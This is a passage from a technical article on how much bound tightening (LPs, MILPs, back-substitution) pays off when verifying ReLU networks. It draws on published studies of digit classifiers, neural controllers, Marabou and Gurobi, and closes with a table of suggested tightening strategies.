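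The size of the tree is unknown before the search, so a verifier can first search without tightening for as long as tightening would take. Easy queries finish in that time. If the query is still open, the verifier tightens the bounds and restarts the search. As long as tightening doesn't lengthen the search, this rule takes at most three times as long as the faster of always tightening and never tightening. Hybrid MILP follows a similar rule when it runs α,β-CROWN first.

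### Why 2^m overstates the saving

Stabilizing ten neurons divides the 2^m possible combinations by 1,024, but the search tree usually shrinks by much less.

One reason is that many combinations never occur. Each combination that does occur corresponds to a linear region, a part of the input space where the network computes a single linear function. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) describes 2^m as a trivial upper limit on the number of regions and lists sharper limits that depend on the number of inputs. For two inputs and one layer of n ReLUs, one such limit is 1 + n + n·(n - 1)/2. A layer of 50 neurons then has at most 1,276 regions, compared with about 10^15 combinations.

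In the small network, this formula limits the three first-layer neurons to seven regions. They form only six, because the lines a1 = 0, a2 = 0 and a3 = 0 all meet at one point. For images, which have hundreds of inputs, the sharper limit may be no lower than 2^n for a layer of n neurons. But Plate and colleagues note that trained networks typically don't reach such limits.

The search also settles many combinations at once. If it settles every branch within 12 splits, it visits at most 8,191 nodes, whether the network has 40 unstable neurons or 400. Stabilizing a neuron that the search would never have split halves 2^m but removes no split. It can still help by removing that neuron's loose triangle relaxation.

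Stabilizing the neuron with bias -1.25 halves the number of combinations from 16 to 8, but it saves the verifier almost no work in ruling out an output of 0.1. An ordinary search could split on this neuron first, close the inactive branch immediately, and split on the neurons of a1 and a2 in the active branch, for a total of nine nodes. The MILP that proves the neuron inactive has to make the same two splits, so it solves seven LPs. In a larger network, the same bound could save those splits in many branches or many later queries.

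Because of these effects, the reliable way to find N0 and N1 is to run a sample of queries with and without tightening and count the nodes.

### Digit classifiers with three kinds of bounds

Three studies measured how tighter bounds affect a later optimization problem. All three gave a complete MILP to Gurobi instead of using an SMT-style search. The two kinds of search choose splits and compute bounds differently, so the gains may not be the same size in an SMT-style search.

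Badilla and colleagues trained 96 classifiers of handwritten digits, one for each combination of four network shapes, two kinds of regularization (a penalty on large weights during training), three regularization strengths, and four thresholds for deleting small weights. For every neuron they computed an LP bound and a MILP bound, with a limit of one hour per bound. They also computed "naive" bounds, which use one worst-case value for a whole layer. These are looser than the bounds from ordinary interval arithmetic, so comparing LP bounds with them exaggerates how much an LP would improve on interval bounds.

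The LP bounds were close to the MILP bounds, though the difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, an LP bound in a network with ten layers of 100 neurons was twice as large as the MILP bound. LPs were also faster, and their running time depended less on how the network had been trained. Stronger regularization and more deleted weights made the MILPs much faster, which suggests that MILP tightening is worth trying on such networks.

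Badilla and colleagues then tested the bounds on verification problems. They used one network of each shape and one image of each digit, and gave Gurobi an hour to search for a perturbation that changes the label.

- Over all networks, MILP bounds led to the most problems solved to optimality, followed by LP bounds and then naive bounds.
- When they also counted problems that came within 1% of optimality, LP bounds did better overall.
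- On shallow networks, naive bounds worked about as well as the others.
- On a network with two layers of 800 neurons, LP bounds did better than MILP bounds.
- On the deepest networks, MILP bounds did best.

The hour did not include tightening time, which Badilla and colleagues left out because its importance depends on how often the bounds are reused. Leaving it out favours MILP bounds, since computing just one could take as long as the whole verification run. Even so, MILP bounds were clearly better only on deep networks, so LPs are the safer default for a single query.

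They apparently computed one set of bounds per network, not one for the small box around each image, so the bounds were reusable across images but looser than local ones. Tjeng and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of bounds suggests that shrinking the input region can matter more than switching from LPs to MILPs.

### The study of 1,080 networks

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* used networks with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. Each network approximated one of three mathematical test functions with two inputs. Gurobi had 300 seconds to find the input that minimizes the network's output, which is an optimization task rather than verification of a property.

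With LP bounds, solving took on average 0.57 times as long as with interval bounds, but the number of problems solved within the time limit rose only from 911 to 912. The LPs therefore mainly sped up problems that interval bounds could already solve.

The study doesn't state whether the 0.57 includes the tightening time. If it doesn't, the break-even test limits how long the LPs may take. On a problem that needs 100 seconds with interval bounds, the later solve saves 43 seconds. The largest networks have 500 hidden neurons and need up to 1,000 LPs, so the LPs may average at most 0.043 seconds each. The study didn't test MILP tightening, on the grounds that it quickly takes more time than it saves afterwards.

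Changing the training had a much larger effect than tightening the bounds. The table compares each change with otherwise similar networks that lack it.

| Change | Problems solved, without and with | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LP tightening | 911 and 912 of 1,080 | 0.57 |
| Rescaling the weights, then LP tightening | 303 and 299 of 360 | 0.47 |
| Regularization of strength 10^-5 | 151 and 352 of 360 | 0.11 |
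| Dropout of 10% | 217 and 146 of 240 | 5.8 |

Rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a constant and divides its outgoing weights by the same constant, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which makes the trained network more redundant. Adding rescaling to LP tightening improved the time ratio, but Gurobi solved slightly fewer problems.

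If the network can still be retrained, regularization is therefore worth considering before bounding programs. Another option is to prune the network by deleting weights or neurons. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, pruning made optimization between ten and ten thousand times faster. Both methods change the network, so the retrained or pruned version has to be the one that is both verified and used.

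### Neural controllers and repeated queries

*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) lists tightening time and solving time separately, so it provides both figures needed for the break-even test. Sosnin and Tsay trained 100 networks with six layers of 10 neurons and 100 with a single layer of 60, all to control a system with four state variables. They limited Gurobi to one hour per problem.

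In the first task, Gurobi had to find how far the system can move in a given direction after four time steps. The MILP contains one copy of the network for each step, so a six-layer controller becomes a chain of 24 layers. The table shows average times in seconds for this design. The total is the sum of the two averages and is only approximate, because the solving times cover only the problems that Gurobi solved with every kind of bound.

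| Bounds | Tightening | Solving | Total | Solved of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 | 996 | 996 | 76 |
| Back-substitution (CROWN) | 1.4 | 933 | 935 | 73 |
| Back-substitution, optimized slopes | 65 | 572 | 637 | 82 |
| LP with big-M relaxation | 9.4 | 423 | 433 | 86 |
| LP with inputs in four groups | 85 | 272 | 357 | 96 |
| MILP | 1,126 | 5.7 | 1,132 | 100 |

The plain LPs took 9 seconds longer than interval arithmetic and saved 573 seconds of solving, about sixty times the added time. The LPs with four groups, which use the tighter encoding that Tsay and colleagues proposed in 2021, had the lowest total time for a single query. MILP tightening had the highest total time, even though it made the final problem almost trivial.

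The result changes when several queries share the same input region. To enclose all the states that the system can reach, Gurobi has to solve the final problem for several directions, but one set of bounds is valid for all of them. With n queries, the condition becomes

T < n × (time saved per query).

Compared with the four-group LPs, MILP tightening takes 1,041 seconds longer but saves 266 seconds per direction, so it is faster overall for four or more directions. An enclosure in four dimensions needs at least five directions, so MILP tightening is the best choice here if the user needs one. The MILP bounds also give a box around the reachable states, and Sosnin and Tsay point out that this may already be enough to show the controller is safe.

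The controllers with a single layer of 60 neurons were easier, and Gurobi solved all 100 problems with every kind of bound. With interval bounds, it took about 63 seconds on average. The plain LPs had the lowest total, 47 seconds. MILP tightening took 431 seconds and would become fastest only with 19 or more directions.

In the second task, Gurobi looked for the largest difference between the network and the exact controller it was trained to imitate. For the six-layer networks, MILP tightening took only 5.5 seconds and reduced solving time from 1,238 seconds with interval bounds to 885, so the tightest bounds were clearly worth computing. The gain was limited because much of the difficulty came from the exact controller's part of the MILP, which tighter neuron bounds do not affect.

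Badilla and colleagues propose naive bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers. Sosnin and Tsay suggest nearly the opposite, with tighter methods in early layers and faster ones later. Neither group tested its suggestion. The measurements support part of each. LP bounds are nearly exact in early layers, so MILPs can tighten them only slightly, but loose early bounds would loosen the bounds in every later layer. A reasonable compromise is interval arithmetic in the first layer, LPs in the next layers, and MILPs only where the LP bounds have become loose and enough time remains.

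### Root tightening in Marabou

There is much less evidence about SMT-style verifiers. Besides VeriStable's comparison of its own configurations, the most relevant test is of Shmuel and Katz's extension of Marabou, which solves LPs with joint constraints on a few selected neurons. They ran the extension only at the root, because running it repeatedly would have taken too much time, and used DeepPoly back-substitution for the rest of the search.

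They tested 344 queries on six digit classifiers, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query. They also ran a version without joint constraints that solves LPs in forward and backward passes at the root. This run is the closest available test of what the LPs contribute on their own.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly only | LPs at the root | LPs with joint constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
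| LeakyReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 33 | 98 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 29 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 10 | 29 |
| LeakyReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 194 | 301 |

With the LPs alone, Marabou solved one more query on one network and nine fewer on another. The increase from 202 to 301 therefore came from adding the joint constraints, so it is not evidence that ordinary bounding programs save more time than they take in Marabou. None of the networks is a plain ReLU network. A LeakyReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, and the other functions in the table need different relaxations. The result may be different on ReLU networks, but it is a good reason to test LP tightening in Marabou before relying on it.

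Average times are harder to interpret because Shmuel and Katz average only over the queries each version solved. On the network with 14 layers, the average was 16 seconds with DeepPoly and 1,321 seconds with joint constraints. But the version with joint constraints solved three more queries, and if those took close to the limit, they could account for the whole difference. A fair comparison would use the queries both versions solved, or count each timeout as 14,100 seconds.

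On most of the networks, dozens of easy queries took longer with the extension than without it. The search would have finished quickly anyway, so there was little time for the tighter bounds to save. The 4,000-node tree showed the same pattern.

Repeating the tightening also helped little. With a single round at the root, the extended version solved 298 queries in 451 seconds on average, compared with 301 in 619 seconds with up to ten rounds. The choice of neurons made a larger difference, as the number solved fell to 273 when the extension picked neurons at random.

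### Using the time for GPU branching instead

A verifier could instead spend the tightening time searching more nodes. This is attractive on a GPU, which can bound many subproblems at once and so lowers the average time per node. If that average falls from 0.05 to 0.001 seconds, 300 seconds of tightening must eliminate 300,000 nodes to break even, instead of 6,000.

However, extra search time adds little depth when the number of nodes doubles at every level. A full tree with 17 splits on every path has about 262,000 nodes, so those 300 seconds cover roughly 17 levels, and another 300 seconds add only one more. If tightening saves one split on every path, it helps as much as doubling the search time.

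This explains why more time helped α,β-CROWN so little in Liao and colleagues' tests of Hybrid MILP. Raising its time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds, a factor of 67, allows about six more splits per path. Tighter bounds are the only realistic way to finish queries that need dozens more splits. If a query needs only a few more, GPU branching is likely to finish before a CPU has solved the bounding programs.

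The GPU's advantage also depends on the network's size. In the 24-layer problems above, optimizing the slopes of back-substitution took 65 seconds, while solving the plain LPs took 9 seconds and gave tighter bounds. The slopes converged slowly in such a deep chain. Sosnin and Tsay found that a GPU made little difference for networks this small. On networks with thousands of neurons, optimizing the slopes is usually faster, because the LPs are larger and the GPU has enough work to run in parallel.

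A verifier can sometimes tighten bounds and search at the same time, with the CPU solving the bounding programs while the GPU searches. Zhang and colleagues similarly had the CPU generate cutting planes during the search. The GPU can use each new root bound in every subproblem that is still open. If the CPU would otherwise be idle, tightening adds almost nothing to the elapsed time, so even a small reduction in nodes makes it worthwhile.

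Leading competition tools also combine the two approaches: α,β-CROWN has used a MILP solver alongside its GPU search, and NeuralSAT includes VeriStable's bounding programs.

### Tightening that Gurobi already does

When a verifier passes the whole query to Gurobi as a MILP, Gurobi may tighten the bounds itself. *Using Trained Machine Learning Predictors in Gurobi* (Bonami and Achterberg, 2023) describes the OBBT added in Gurobi 10. This OBBT improved performance by only 1% on ordinary mixed-integer models that take at least 100 seconds, but Bonami and Achterberg report a big improvement on models that contain ReLU networks.

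Gurobi receives only a list of constraints, so it must first identify which variables belong to the same layer. All outputs of one layer appear in nearly the same constraints, namely the weighted sums of the next layer, so a clustering algorithm groups variables that appear in similar sets of constraints. Gurobi can then tighten the bounds layer by layer. The algorithm abandons the grouping if every group has fewer than 10 variables, so Gurobi may miss the layers of a very narrow network.

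Badilla and colleagues used Gurobi 9.1.2, which did not yet have this tightening feature. Sosnin and Tsay used version 10, and the study of 1,080 networks used version 11 with default settings. In the latter two studies, the runs with interval bounds probably already included some of Gurobi's own tightening, so the reported gains would be in addition to it.

Users of Marabou's `--milp` mode should therefore test whether external tightening improves on Gurobi's defaults before adding it. Gurobi's built-in method can't replace external tightening in Marabou's own search, where Gurobi solves LPs for individual search states. Those LPs contain no binary variables, and Gurobi doesn't return tighter neuron bounds for the next state, so the verifier has to compute and store them itself.

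### Choosing how much to tighten

The table gives starting points based on these results. They apply once the verifier has run back-substitution and, if possible, a short trial search. The size limits are rough because they come from separate experiments with different networks, hardware and solvers.

| ReLUs in the network | Unstable after back-substitution | Expected difficulty | Queries on one input region | Suggested tightening |
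|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Few | Easy; the trial search finishes | Any number | None |
| Up to a few hundred | Many | Hard | One | LPs for all unstable neurons at the root, then short MILPs for those with a bound near zero |
| Up to a few hundred | Many | Hard | Several | LPs, then MILPs for all neurons that are still unstable; keep the bounds for later queries |
| About 500 to 20,000 | Many | Hard | One | Optimized slopes on a GPU, then partial MILPs with few binary variables |
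| About 500 to 20,000 | Many | Hard | Several | The same, with more binary variables and longer time limits |
| More than 100,000 | Few | Moderate | Any number | GPU back-substitution and branching |
| More than 100,000 | Many | Hard | Any number | Programs for a small selection of neurons, within a fixed share of the time limit |

The rows for 500 to 20,000 ReLUs are based mainly on the tests of Hybrid MILP, in which the largest network that was hard to verify had 16,634 ReLUs. The last row has the weakest support because the only network of that size in those tests was easy to verify.

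Checking ten properties of a controller over one range of states counts as several queries on one region, provided that the verifier computes the bounds without using the negated postcondition. Checking 100 different images involves a different region for each query, because each image has its own input box.

### Signs of wasted tightening

Logging the tightening time T, the number of nodes and the time per node is enough to detect most cases where tightening wastes time. Suppose tightening takes 60 seconds and each node takes 0.05 seconds. If a sample query drops from 50,000 nodes to 47,000, the search is 150 seconds shorter, so the total time falls by 90 seconds. If it drops only to 49,500, the search is 25 seconds shorter, so the total time rises by 35 seconds. Counting stabilized neurons isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because the search might never have split on those neurons.

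Several other patterns suggest that a verifier should tighten less:

- Most searches finish in less time than the tightening took. A short trial search would have settled these queries without any bounding programs.
- A second round of programs changes few bounds. Further rounds will probably change even fewer, as in Marabou, where nine additional rounds gained three queries.
- Many MILPs reach their time limit with a proved bound no better than the LP bound. Fewer binary variables or fewer layers per program would use the time better than a slightly longer limit.
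- Sampled inputs show that most of the remaining neurons take both signs, and tightening them no longer narrows the ranges in later layers.
- Longer time limits stabilize more neurons, but the total time stays the same or rises. Marabou's iterative propagation reached this point at 8 seconds per ReLU.
- With node tightening, the time per node grows by a larger factor than the number of nodes shrinks. The verifier should then solve them only near the root.
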